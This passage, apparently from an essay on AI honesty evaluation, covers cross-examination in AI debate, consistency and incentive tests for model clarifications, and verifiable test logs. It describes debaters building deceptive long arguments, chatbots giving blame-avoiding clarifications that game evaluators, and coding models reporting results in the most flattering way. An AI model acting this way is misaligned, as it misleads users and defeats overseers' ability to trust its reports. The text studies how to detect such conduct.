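With prime numbers, the honest debater can expose the trick in a sentence, but the physics problems were harder. In one, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub, and the debaters argued about the water that "the iceberg" displaces. "The iceberg" might or might not include the trapped air, and "displaces" also had several senses. Debaters had only about 250 characters to make a point, which was too few to clarify all of this. The judge couldn't penalise every ambiguous statement either, because the honest debater made them too.

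Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids the attack. If the copy answers that both end points count, the honest debater attacks the addition, and if it answers that only the upper one counts, the honest debater attacks the second claim. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

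Organisers can copy an AI model exactly but not a person, so for human debaters Barnes and Christiano suggested replaying the debate from an earlier point, or questioning a teammate who had seen only the early rounds. Both substitutes rely partly on good faith. AISI reports that more recent experiments with human debaters haven't used cross-examination. It lists as an open problem whether the benefit of cross-examination can be reproduced.

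Cross-examination also doesn't stop one dishonest strategy. A debater can build a long argument for a wrong answer in which every term is clear and almost every step is correct. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If there are 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. Searching longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the debates were meant for arguments too large for anyone to check in full.

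The judge also can't reject long arguments just because the opponent distrusts them, since a dishonest debater can claim that any sound argument has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct long arguments of this kind for all the physics problems they were studying. AISI mentions a form of debate, introduced in 2025, that is meant to avoid the problem under certain conditions, but says that nobody has tested it in practice.

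### Whether a clarification shows what the system meant

An evaluator can question a chatbot in the same way. But the training that shaped the chatbot's original answer also shaped its clarification. If the shop asks its chatbot what it meant by "We have processed your refund", the chatbot can avoid blame by answering "I meant that we had approved it." An evaluator who then puts all the weight on that reading will raise the target from 0.55 to 1. The chatbot gets the full score for a sentence that misled 45% of customers, so the questioning has increased the reward for ambiguity. The clarification-based weights that Evans and colleagues suggest have a similar weakness.

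A clarification helps the customers who receive it, and the evaluator should count only those customers as helped. If 20% of those who misunderstood ask a follow-up question and get a true answer, the share who end up with a true belief rises to 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.64. Better still, the developer can have the chatbot clarify its draft before sending it, so that every customer sees the clear version.

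For honesty the evaluator does need to know what the system meant, and repeated questioning can show whether it has a stable answer. Suppose each copy of a system says that "some of the tests passed" meant "some but not all" with probability p, and otherwise says that it meant "at least some". The chance that n copies give at least one contradictory pair of answers is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.7, two copies contradict each other 42% of the time, and at least two out of ten copies do so 97% of the time. At p = 0.95, the figure for ten copies is only 40%. Ten matching answers are therefore good evidence that the system usually explains its words the same way.

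Consistent explanations from the system are not good evidence that its account is true, because a system that has learned which answer avoids blame will give it every time. To test for this, the evaluator can vary what the system has to gain. One group of copies continues the original conversation with a message saying that every test passed, and another with a message saying that two tests failed. Both groups then explain what "some of the tests passed" meant. If 80 of 100 copies in the first group choose "at least some" and only 10 of 100 in the second group do, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 70. The copies are choosing a meaning to fit the facts, as a charitable reader would, so the evaluator learns nothing from their answers beyond the test results.

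Even if both groups give the same answer, it could be a dictionary definition that has little to do with how the system uses the word. The evaluator can check the answer against the system's behaviour in situations where the outcome is known. If the answer is that the system uses "some" only for partial success, but it also uses the word after 90% of fully successful runs, the answer is wrong.

Such mistakes seem plausible because Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models had trouble predicting a buyer's words, and Liu and Cohan found shifting hedges. Neither study tested whether models can explain their earlier responses, so the findings suggest where to look for errors but don't measure how common they are.

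A model's written reasoning may show which meaning it intended, but OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) that such reasoning had become harder to monitor in that model.

Evidence that a system can't fake is more useful than its account of itself. Sobel describes games in which speakers can be vague but can't lie, because they can document what they say. Suppose a coding model can attach a complete log of ten tests and always reports its results in the way that makes it look most successful. If all ten passed, it will attach the log. A missing log therefore suggests that at most nine passed, so a model with nine passes will attach its log as well, and so on for lower scores. A reader can then treat "some of the tests passed" without a log as a sign that the results were as bad as possible.

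This reasoning works only if readers know that the model could have attached the log and assume the worst when it doesn't. If readers give the model the benefit of the doubt, it can stay vague. A developer can avoid relying on readers' suspicion by requiring the model to attach the log.

Some claims can be documented in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove a certain level of skill by playing, but can't prove that it goes no higher, because the audience may suspect a deliberately bad performance. Similarly, a coding model can show that it is able to fix a fault by fixing it. But if it says, "I couldn't find a way to fix this," it can't prove that it tried its best, even with a log of failed attempts.
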